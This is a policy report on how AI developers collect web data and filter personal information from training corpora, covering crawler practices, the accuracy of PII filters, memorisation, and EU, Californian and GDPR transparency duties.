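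These figures come from the DPC's review of its own work and measure its activity. The 180 products include face recognition, age checks and recommender systems, so the figure doesn't show how many language models were trained on less personal data as a result of the DPC's work. The DPC started 57% of the 2025 engagements that Arthur Cox describes, and companies started the other 43%. But cooperation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can choose to disclose less.

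Transparency was the most frequent problem. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that it came up in 72% of the supervision team's "decisions", which probably means recommendations, since the team works separately from formal inquiries. The DPC told companies that explaining their processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. It also warned them against notices that are hard to find or sit in features people don't use. A social network can follow this advice by sending its users a notification, but a crawler operator can only publish a notice on its own website, where the people whose data it collects are unlikely to see it.

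Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read once a user connected an email or messaging account. After talks with the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which told them that training on private communications breaches the GDPR, they committed not to, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026). This is the DPC's firmest result on AI training so far. Some of the companies also promised not to train on special category data, and talks on that continue.

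The DPC did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so outsiders can't check them. A case involving X had come to light a few weeks earlier. X confirmed that it had suspended training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a Politico report.

The DPC negotiated conditions for training on public posts but got the companies to give up their plan for private messages. Part of its reasoning concerned people who write to an agent's user without knowing that the agent reads their messages. Someone whose illness is mentioned in a neighbour's public post is just as unaware, though anyone can read the post.

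### What labs say about their crawlers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each describe one set of crawling rules for the whole web. None of them appears to have announced separate treatment for pages from Europe or India.

OpenAI collects training pages with a crawler called GPTBot, which site owners can refuse in robots.txt. The company has said that it uses only openly available web pages and does not seek out paywalled material. It has also said that it filters out spam, adult content and sites that mainly aggregate personal information. The last of these is one of the few exclusions that a leading lab has described as aimed at personal data. It would cover a people-search site that lists home addresses, but not a forum or a recruiter's server.

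According to the system cards Anthropic published with its Claude models in 2025, its crawler follows robots.txt and does not access pages that require a password, sign-in or CAPTCHA. These rules exclude members-only forums, some of which would count as public in Singapore. They protect few of the people discussed on open forums, because they depend on how a site controls access, not on what people write there.

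Google fetches pages with its ordinary search crawler, so a site that blocked the crawler to stay out of Google's models would also disappear from its search engine. In 2023 Google added a robots.txt signal, Google-Extended, that lets a site refuse the use of its pages to train Gemini and still appear in search results.

Meta introduced a crawler for training data, Meta-ExternalAgent, in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 paper, published the same year, describes removing websites likely to contain large amounts of personally identifiable information. The company has not published the list of sites, so outsiders cannot tell whether European people-search sites were more or less likely to be removed than American ones.

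Chinese labs have disclosed less about crawling. DeepSeek has said that it pretrains mainly on public web pages and data from partners, does not set out to collect personal data, and tries to remove any it collects by accident. Alibaba's reports on its Qwen models describe how it filters web text more than how it collects it. ByteDance runs a crawler called Bytespider. In 2024 Kasada, which sells bot-blocking software, accused Bytespider of ignoring robots.txt and fetching pages many times faster than GPTBot. Kasada benefits from alarm about crawlers, but site owners made similar complaints. Under China's TC260 document, providers should not collect pages whose owners refuse crawling through robots.txt, so Bytespider's reported conduct would not meet the guidance if ByteDance trained a domestic chatbot on those pages.

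A single policy is also easier to run. A French woman may blog in English on an American platform, and a London news site may report on a man in Pune, so a web address is a poor guide to whose data a page contains. A developer that wanted to give Europeans extra protection would have to guess who they were on each page or apply the stricter rule everywhere. Applying it everywhere is cheaper if the developer plans to sell one model worldwide. The EDPB's recommended exclusions, such as sites mainly for minors, would likewise be easy to apply to the whole crawl.

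The lack of documented differences is weak evidence that none exist, because labs rarely publish which sites they crawl. Researchers could use server logs from similar French, Indian and American sites to compare visits by GPTBot or ClaudeBot. The logs would show which pages the crawlers fetched, but not which ones the labs kept.

### Refusals by site owners

The best-documented national difference in crawling comes from website owners. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, checked the most widely used news sites in ten countries at the end of 2023. He found that 48% of them refused OpenAI's crawler, with national figures ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Only 24% used Google's signal to refuse AI use. A lab that obeyed every refusal would therefore have collected a larger share of these news sites in Poland than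 in the United States, regardless of either country's privacy law.

Restrictions on crawling spread quickly across the wider web. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training datasets, studied the sites behind C4, a public corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 Common Crawl release. In 2024 they found that, within a year, robots.txt files had come to fully restrict about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

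These percentages describe what a new crawl should leave out, not what earlier corpora contain.

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary in most countries, and compliance seems to have fallen. TollBit reported that AI bots ignored these files in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in such figures because it helps publishers charge AI companies for access. Many of these requests probably came from bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, so the figure is a poor measure of how training crawlers behave. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, so those customers don't have to rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt.

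Most of this activity concerns copyright and money. EU copyright law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder opts out, which a publisher can do through robots.txt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to follow robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls when crawling, and to leave out known piracy sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory that keeps these promises across its whole crawl treats an Indian publisher the same as a German one.

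Labs attribute much less of what they leave out to privacy. OpenAI's filter for sites that aggregate personal information and Llama 3's filter for sites with a lot of personal details are clear examples of privacy filtering. Login walls protect both a publisher's subscription income and a user's expectation of a limited audience. A lab that obeys robots.txt for copyright reasons may also improve its position under the legitimate interests test.

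The two motives can lead to very different results for the same text. In 2024 Reddit, which had licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI, blocked crawlers that had no agreement with it. If a stranger had written about the neighbour's epilepsy on Reddit, those two labs would have received the post and other labs that obeyed the block would not, but nobody would have asked her in either case. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping without a licence. It argued, among other things, that its licensees receive a signal when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete it too. This protects the stranger if he deletes his post, but the neighbour would still depend on him to do so.

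Robots.txt helps people most when they control the site that publishes their data. A blogger can refuse GPTBot and ClaudeBot with a few lines of text if her hosting service lets her edit the file. A company director can't do the same for his entry in the company register. A recruiter who forgot to put a password on a folder of résumés is unlikely to have blocked crawlers from it.

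## How personal data is filtered from web text

A personal-data filter finds personal data in a corpus and masks it or removes the page. Developers of open corpora describe their filters in some detail, and most of these filters look for text with a fixed format, such as an email address. They therefore treat a page the same way whichever country's law protects the people on it.

### Excluding whole sites

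The filter that needs the least computation checks web addresses against a list, without analyzing the pages themselves. OpenAI uses such a filter to exclude sites that aggregate personal information, as Meta did for Llama 3. The best-documented site filter uses robots.txt files, in which site owners state which crawlers they refuse. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of Swiss universities built it for their open model of the same name. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013, including crawls made before the refusal. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others.

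The filter kept sites without a reachable robots.txt file. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the same filter to a dataset of web pages with images, and it removed about 2%. Keeping only domains whose robots.txt file they had on record would have removed about 96%.

### Patterns for emails, phone numbers and passwords

The next method searches the text for strings that match a pattern, such as the permitted characters, @ sign and domain name that make up an email address. The Apertus team used such patterns to mask email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs (international bank account numbers). They skipped code and mathematics, where too many harmless strings look like personal data. FineWeb, a large public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, masks email addresses and public IP addresses but may still contain names and phone numbers. Developers reuse each other's corpora,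 so these choices spread. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, relied on the dataset makers' filters instead of building its own.

The lists of patterns are short because patterns for some kinds of personal data, such as phone numbers, mostly match other strings. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* improved on earlier patterns with extra rules, such as rejecting invalid area codes and numbers that appear near the word ISBN. The researchers ran the patterns over the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, and checked samples by hand. They estimated that 77% of the detected email addresses were real, but only 57% of the IP addresses and 22% of the US phone numbers. Masking every detected phone number would therefore also mask between three and four other numbers for each real one. One false match was 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which starts with a Dallas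 area code. Card numbers are easier to detect because they contain a check digit that rules out about nine in ten random strings of digits.

Software can check passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another's service) much better than home addresses or diagnoses, because it can try them. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 credentials that still worked. They were spread over 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, the scan did not cover DeepSeek's own corpus. Most of these credentials belong to businesses, but they show how much unintended material a crawler collects from open pages.

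### Names

Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained model that labels each word in its context. This takes far more computation than matching patterns. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool, combines patterns with name recognition. The Pile researchers considered it slightly more accurate than patterns alone but much too slow for a pretraining corpus. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) suggests using patterns for everything that has a fixed format and a stripped-down model for names only. Its test used 100 invented résumés with ten first names and ten surnames, which are far easier to filter than web text.

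*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applied name recognition to a pretraining corpus to stop a model from memorising facts about people, places and organisations. The researchers checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that it caught about 87% of the names. The names it missed were more likely to be rare. That mattered little for their purpose but matters a lot for privacy, because people whose names seldom appear online are mostly private individuals.

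OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, reduces the computation needed by labelling a whole passage in one pass. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, list preparing training corpora among the model's intended uses. They also warn that it may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional customs, and that it is not a "legal determination system".

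*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports tests of the filter of that name on 32 datasets. The tests used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect filter. The average score was 0.78 for email addresses but 0.40 for people's names. On encyclopedia-style text, the score for names was 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. If the filter does as badly in Bulgarian, which also uses the Cyrillic alphabet, it would protect people in Bulgaria, an EU country, less well than Americans, although the law protects Bulgarians more.

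### Judging the whole document

A classifier can instead decide whether to keep a whole document in the corpus. *Olmo 3* took this approach with its academic PDFs after finding that the same facts can be harmless in one document and private in another. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the paper was written for the public. One language model read the first page of each PDF and looked for identity numbers, logins, or medical and employment details tied to a named person. A smaller model read the first 5,000 characters and labelled the type of document. Rules then dropped documents that contained personal data and whose type was not "intended for public dissemination".

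This filter comes closest of the group to sorting texts by their intended audience, but it missed anything private after the first page or so. The team used it on 156 million PDFs. Running it on Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would have meant processing about sixty times as many documents.

### Masking, replacing or dropping

When a filter finds personal data, dropping the whole page is the safest response, but this loses the rest of the text, so most developers mask the data instead. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing email addresses and phone numbers with a marker for the type of data. The company does this only for corpora it collected itself.

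Markers also leave odd gaps in the text. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the smaller datasets used after pretraining, replaces a name with an invented one and uses it throughout the document. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) has a language model rewrite the text and choose the replacements. Invented names read better than markers, but if the software renames the neighbour "John Smith", the corpus links epilepsy to a name that many real people have.

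Some developers do not filter personal data from the original text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on a medical language model, acknowledges that its web sources may contain personal and health data "all already publicly accessible". The developers added no filter to the raw text, but they used a language model to replace personal details in the rephrased version of the corpus. The project ran on a French national computing centre, so the GDPR, which has no exemption for public data, very probably applies.

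Closed labs disclose much less. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card that it filters training data to reduce personal information. Anthropic's 2025 system cards mention deduplication and classification, and Google's cards for Gemini 2.5 mention deduplication and filtering for safety and quality. None of these descriptions includes the rules, the error rates or the amount of data removed, so outsiders can't compare these labs' filters with the open ones.

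### How much gets through

Suppose a corpus has N pages and a share p of them contain personal data. A filter's recall, r, is the share of those pages that it catches, so N × p × (1 − r) pages with personal data stay in the corpus. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of pages without personal data that it flags, so N × (1 − p) × f of those pages are lost or damaged.

Olmo 3's web collection has 9.7 billion pages after deduplication (N). Good estimates of the share of web pages with personal data (p) are scarce, so this example uses the share of PDFs that Ai2 dropped, 4.9%, which gives 475 million pages with personal data. Uppala measured Privacy Filter's recall (r) and its precision, the share of its alarms that are right. The number of false alarms is N × p × r × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

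| Text used in the test | Recall | Precision | Pages with personal data left in | Harmless pages flagged | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 85% | 86% | 72 million | 65 million | 0.7% |
| Financial | 49% | 64% | 242 million | 132 million | 1.4% |
| Medical and health | 82% | 32% | 87 million | 811 million | 8.8% |

These figures are rough, because the tests counted strings rather than pages and used mostly synthetic text packed with personal data. Such data is rarer on the web, so a larger share of detections there would be false, and the figures in the fifth column are probably too low. The result for medical text is the most worrying, because removing health data matters most under European law. A lab using this filter would damage about two harmless passages for each correct detection and still miss almost a fifth of the personal data.

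Better filters help, but the size of N limits how much. A recall of 99% would still leave 4.8 million pages in the corpus.

### The CommonPool audit

Counts of what a real filter missed are rare. The best-known come from Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest official version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read the text inside the images, flagged possible personal data with Presidio and keyword searches, and checked the results by eye because many of Presidio's flags were false.

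Researchers searched a thousandth of an image collection for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images that they could still download. Removing the illegible and obviously fake ones left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile, news report or similar page matched it on at least three details, which left 168. Scaled up to the whole collection, this gives an estimate of 168,000 résumés, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The figure that people usually quote, 136,000, is the bottom of that range. The true number is probably higher, since the method left out anyone without a public profile. The most common countries in the 168 résumés were India and the United States.

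Hong and colleagues tested the tool that CommonPool's curators had used to find and blur faces. The curators had estimated its recall at 90.5%. The researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the first tool had found none, and a manual check confirmed real people in 854 of them. At that rate, the full collection has about 109 million images with missed faces, with an interval from 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were tiny, so fewer of these images show recognisable people. Rekognition also misses faces, so the true count is higher.

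The audit did not measure a text corpus. A text-only crawl contains no faces or image-only résumés, but it would include résumés published as web pages, which the audit did not count. The curators also had no résumé filter equivalent to the email patterns used on text corpora, so the audit's résumé count reflects unfiltered data, whereas its face count covers what a decent filter missed. The sampling method would transfer well to text, and anyone could use it on an open corpus such as Olmo 3's.

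### Whether a filter can follow the law

The table shows how three filters would treat the four test records, assuming that each filter detects what it targets. The first masks email addresses, IP addresses and bank numbers, as Apertus does. The second also masks names and phone numbers. The third is a document classifier like Ai2's.

| Record | Email, IP and bank patterns | Names and phone numbers too | Document classifier | The law |
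|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog biography | Unchanged | Name masked | Kept | India and California: outside the law. EU: probably lawful |
| Director's entry | Unchanged | Name masked | Kept | India: outside the law if an Indian statute requires it. EU: arguable |
| Forum post about epilepsy | Unchanged | Name masked, illness kept | Probably kept, since forums are public | India: no legal ground. EU: find and delete |
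| Leaked résumé | Unchanged | Name and phone number masked, address and career kept | Dropped if the rules treat résumés as private | India: probably covered by the Act. EU: counts against the lab |

The most common kind of filter changes none of the four records. It misses the forum post about a named woman's epilepsy because the post contains nothing with a fixed format, even though both Indian and EU law would keep it out of training. The second filter protects her considerably better, although people who know the forum may still recognise her from the rest of the post. It also masks the blogger and the director, which no law in India or California requires.

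The document classifier does best on the résumé, but it can't distinguish a leaked résumé from one its owner posted, and whether India's Act applies depends on that difference.

Deduplication can remove any evidence that people published their personal data themselves. If a woman posts her biography on her own site and an aggregator later copies it, a rule like Ai2's, which keeps the most recently crawled version, may discard her page and keep the copy.

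A lab could use a language model to draw some of these distinctions, though imperfectly. The model could often identify a first-person page on a personal domain as being about its author, and the lab could run it only on pages where a filter that needs less compute had found a name. None of the open corpora described here includes such a step. It would be more useful in California than in India, because a well-tested classifier might give the lab the "reasonable basis" that California's exemption requires, even when the classification is wrong.

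Some filters do separate private people from public figures. Privacy Filter's label for names covers only private persons. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, used a small language model to judge whether a name in a web address belonged to someone well known, and dropped the page if it did not. It kept email addresses and phone numbers because its team could not reliably separate private contacts from customer support lines. Fame is a poor stand-in for the legal test, however. A statute may have made the director's entry public even though he is not famous, and a celebrity's medical file may be online only because someone leaked it.

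The law seems to have had little influence on how these filters work. The Apertus team set out to comply with the data rules of the EU AI Act, yet its filter covers only one more type of personal data than FineWeb's two, bank account numbers. Apertus also applies robots.txt more strictly, but this concerns site owners' wishes. Following the EDPB's advice to screen for health and other sensitive data would require classifiers, and the documentation for these web corpora doesn't describe using any for this purpose.

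### What models memorise after filtering

One reason to filter personal data is that models can repeat it. In the Pythia experiments, the largest model completed 13.6% of the 483 test items exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. Phone numbers were the hardest, with at most 5% completed. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) tested 15 models on facts about people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and found that models memorised more about people with a larger web presence. A little-known person is therefore at lower risk than a celebrity, though a filter is also more likely to miss their name.

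A model cannot memorise an address that a filter removed before training. The Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. The largest model completed a fifth of the addresses in the test, and at that rate it could complete about 2.5 million of those in the Pile. A filter that caught 90% of the addresses would cut this to about 250,000, if the model memorised the rest at the same rate.

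*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that adding personal data to training can make a model memorise more of the other personal data in the training set, which suggests that filtering also protects the data it misses. But it also found that removing some items can lead the model to memorise others instead. A lab should therefore test what the trained model has memorised, as well as count what its filter removed.

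In 2021 Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication is less effective for short identifiers. Ai2 removed repeated passages only if they were at least 500 bytes long (roughly 500 characters), so a phone number on forty otherwise different pages would normally remain on all forty.

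The Apertus team also changed the training itself. It used the Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of what the model learns to predict, so the model's recall of a text has gaps. When the team inserted passages from old books into the corpus up to 128 times each, the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. It works better for long passages than short ones, since a gap falls inside a six-token email address only about one time in nine. The method also doesn't stop a model from learning a fact and restating it in other words.

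Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation. Of the 1,322 papers on AI privacy they reviewed from 2016 to 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. Far fewer dealt with models that infer private facts or gather scattered ones from the live web. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat, a common answer to password recovery questions, in an online comment. No corpus filter prevents this, because the model reads the page after training. Filtering the forum post would keep the neighbour's epilepsy out of the model's memory, but a chatbot with web search could still find the post if someone asked about her by name.

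## What labs must document about public personal data

Closed labs don't publish the rules or error rates of their personal-data filters, so outsiders depend on what the law makes labs disclose. The EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has required something similar since January 2026. Neither is a data protection law, and a lab can comply with either without revealing how much personal data its corpus contains.

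### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, even if it gives the model away under an open licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers have to fill in. Its main fields cover:

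- Public datasets. The provider names and links every large one, which means any that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. It describes the rest in general terms.
- Private datasets. For data licensed from rights holders, the provider discloses only that agreements exist and which types of data they cover. It names other private datasets only if they are already publicly known.
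- Its own crawling. The provider gives the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period and the kinds of site. It also lists the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from them.
- Processing. The provider describes how it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

The template mentions personal data only twice, both times as an example of the "nature of the content". One mention concerns smaller public datasets, where describing the nature of the content is optional, and the other concerns private datasets that are not publicly known. The fields on crawling do not mention personal data, and no field covers filters for it. The Commission's examples of illegal content are child abuse material, terrorist content and copyright infringement. A lab that filters out health data could describe this voluntarily.

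The domain list is the most useful field for people checking whether a lab has their data, but it has three gaps. It covers only sites crawled by or for the provider, so a lab that gets its web text from Common Crawl only has to name and link the archive. It lists only registered domains, so a blog hosted on a large platform appears under the platform's name. Small sites also probably fall outside the top 10%, so a blogger with her own domain may not find it.

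MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule when the template came out. The figure could mean a tenth of all domains, or only the biggest sites that together supply a tenth of the text, which would be a far shorter list. The first reading is supported by the rule for small companies, which must list 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. That comparison makes sense only if the percentage refers to the number of domains. The list could run to about four million names for a crawl the size of Common Crawl's in August 2026, which reached 40.2 million hosts. A developer can publish that as a downloadable file.

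The Commission expects the summaries to help people exercise their data protection rights, but they do not replace the notices that the GDPR requires. It also recommends that providers answer requests about domains missing from the list, but this is voluntary and worded for copyright holders who want to know whether a provider scraped their works. There is no equivalent recommendation for people who want to know whether a provider scraped their personal data.

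A provider must publish the summary by the time it places a model on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. A provider that trains a model further normally updates the summary every six months. For older models, a provider may omit information that is lost or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as it explains the gaps.

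The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand corrections, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the form properly. Data protection and copyright authorities remain responsible for deciding whether the provider collected the data lawfully.

The Act also requires a more detailed file, which the AI Office can request and the public does not see. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. Developers of most open models are exempt. A regulator could therefore learn how a closed lab filters personal data even if the published summary leaves it out.

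### California's question about personal information

AB 2013 became section 3111 of California's Civil Code. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, if the system came out on or after 1 January 2022. The developer must post documentation on its website before releasing the system or a substantial modification of it, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes performance. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no size threshold and no exemption for open models. The law exempts only systems for security, aircraft operation, and national defence.

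The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets covering twelve topics. The developer states:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how they serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, in ranges if necessary, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
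- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
- when it collected them and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data

The question on cleaning goes further than the EU template, since a developer that filters personal data must disclose the filtering and its purpose. But the disclosure only has to be "high-level", so one sentence may be enough.

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, "as defined in subdivision (v) of Section 1798.140", which excludes publicly available information. A lab could therefore lawfully answer "no" when asked whether a corpus contains personal information, even if the corpus is full of names, careers and opinions, provided every item met one of the CCPA's descriptions of public information.

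The answer can also be "no" because the CCPA protects only Californians. For example, a corpus of private medical records from Pune would contain no personal information as the CCPA defines it unless some of the patients had moved to California.

A lab that trains on a raw web crawl would still be unwise to answer "no". Audits keep finding files such as leaked résumés in these crawls, and a single Californian's résumé would make the answer false if the lab had no reasonable basis to think it public. A lab whose corpus contained only government records, newspapers and personal blogs could defend a "no", even if the corpus described millions of people. A "yes" is also hard to interpret, because it is equally true of a corpus with one phone number and a corpus with a billion health records.

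AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The state is likely to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*; Popular AI).

### Notices and internal records under the GDPR

The GDPR requires labs to document more about people than either transparency law does, but much of that documentation stays internal. When a corpus covers too many people to notify individually, the main public document is a general notice. The EDPB's draft recommends that this notice include a searchable list of domains, which would cover the small sites that the AI Act's list leaves out. The law firm Reed Smith tells its clients to publish source lists "where feasible", which is weaker than the draft's call for a list as complete as possible.

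Internal documents include a record of processing activities, which the regulator can ask to see, and an assessment of whether the processing meets the legitimate interests test. The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of special category data. The lab must describe the processing, evaluate the risks and set out its safeguards, but it does not have to publish the result. The UK's regulator expects an impact assessment for web scraping.

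The neighbour therefore has no right to demand the impact assessment or the AI Office's file, the documents from which she would learn most about how a lab treats posts like the one about her. She can ask the lab what data it holds about her, but similar requests in California have had discouraging results. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent access requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the replies addressed their question about training data, according to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. Those companies could have answered that the CCPA gives no right of access to public information.

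### India and Singapore

Neither country requires a public summary of training data. India's Act requires notices, but not for data covered by its public-data exclusion. From May 2027, companies that the government designates as "significant" controllers must also carry out yearly impact assessments and audits, and report the main findings to the Data Protection Board. These reports are not public and need not cover data that the Act excludes.

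Singapore's closest equivalent is the written assessment for scraping behind a disputable barrier, which goes only to the PDPC. Section 12 of the PDPA requires organisations to explain their data protection policies to anyone who asks. A voluntary 2024 government framework for generative AI suggests disclosures similar to food labels, including the types of training data and how the developer processed them.

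The table compares the public duties field by field. India and Singapore would have nothing in any row.

| Topic | EU AI Act summary | California's AB 2013 | GDPR notice, on the EDPB's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped sites | Top 10% of domains from the provider's own crawl | Sources or owners of datasets, at a high level | List as complete as possible; searchable as good practice |
| Personal data | An example in two fields about other datasets | Yes or no, leaving out public information | Categories of data, public or not |
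| Filtering | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Any cleaning, and its purpose | No separate field, but safeguards help to justify relying on a public notice |
| Dates | Period of crawling and latest data | Period of collection and first use | Collection dates, as good practice |
| Updates | Normally every six months if training continues | Before the release of each substantial modification | Whenever the information changes |

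### OpenAI's two summaries

OpenAI has published documents under both transparency laws. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the EU template and is dated one day before the model's EU release. The Californian one, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is a web page of a few paragraphs.

| Topic | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
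| Coverage | GPT-6 Astra and later releases in its lifecycle | All the company's generative AI systems |
| Personal data | Filtering "to reduce personal information" | Steps to reduce it, but some data "may include" personal information as the CCPA defines it |
| Sources | Common Crawl, GPTBot and types of website | Public, partner, user, human-made and synthetic data |
| Dates | Crawled from March 2013 to May 2026 | Collecting since about 2018 |

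Neither document states how much personal data the filter removed, how much it missed, or whether it screens for health data or only for patterns such as email addresses. OpenAI released Privacy Filter partly for cleaning training corpora, but its EU summary does not state whether the company used it for GPT-6 Astra.

The Californian wording discloses more than the European one, because it states that personal information may remain in the corpus. But "may include" does not answer whether the corpus contains personal information. The definition OpenAI cites also leaves out most of what the blogger, the director and people in the news would recognise as their personal data, so a European reader who took the sentence at face value would underestimate how much personal data the corpus contains.

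In the field for crawled domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and community sites, but the template requires the domains' names. The types suggest where the four records might have come from. The director's entry could be from a government resource and the epilepsy post from a community site, but nobody could confirm either from the summary.

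The dates are also puzzling, because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and so cannot have run a crawler in March 2013. The earlier date may be when someone else first captured the pages, but the template has a separate field for public archives such as Common Crawl. A person checking whether the corpus includes a page deleted in 2016 would get different answers from the two documents.

### What other labs publish

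Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* covers the same topics as a GDPR notice. It lists the company's sources as public web pages, third-party datasets, data from users who opted in or whose conversations Anthropic flagged, and internally generated data. Anthropic writes that it is not looking for information about particular people, but that some material will "incidentally contain personal information", such as names. Anthropic admits this more clearly than OpenAI does in its EU summary, and does not rely on the CCPA's narrow definition. However, "incidentally" describes Anthropic's purpose, and a corpus collected for other reasons can still describe hundreds of millions of people.

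Anthropic has also posted a summary for California. Like OpenAI's, it names no specific dataset, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The law firm expects smaller developers to copy these early examples, which would make vague answers the norm. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that the text looks machine-written and that the leading labs are not taking the law seriously, though the summary's lack of detail matters more than who drafted it.

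Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through California's questions in order. For sources and owners, it lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a description that would fit almost any commercial lab.

The broadest comparison of the EU documents is *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In early December 2026, it listed 80 published summaries and 46 other models that the lab thinks need one. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, Mistral Large 3 got C for both, and Meta's Muse Spark got C and D+. The highest grades went to small or public projects, such as the French startup Pleias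 and the Swiss universities' Apertus. The lab devised the grades itself, and they mostly reflect copyright concerns, so they measure privacy disclosure imperfectly.

Its August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no provider had named the specific sites it crawls. Most providers disclosed that they used Common Crawl but did not say which releases. If they had, anyone could search the archive's public index for a page and learn whether the lab had downloaded it, though not whether it passed the lab's filters. The review also found that Google used one document for a whole family of models and that Mistral left out the name of its crawler, which site owners need to block it specifically in robots.txt.

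The timing of the summaries suggests that labs respond more to enforcement than to the duty itself. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries under the template, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began and more than seven months after the model came out. In August the Dublin researchers found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December their list also included ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

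### Which law the documents follow

No large commercial lab publishes a single worldwide account of its domains, the categories of personal data it uses and its safeguards for sensitive data. Labs would publish one if they wrote their documentation to the strictest law. If they instead followed each local law fully, their EU summaries would name domains, and their Californian answers on personal information would be a clear yes or no.

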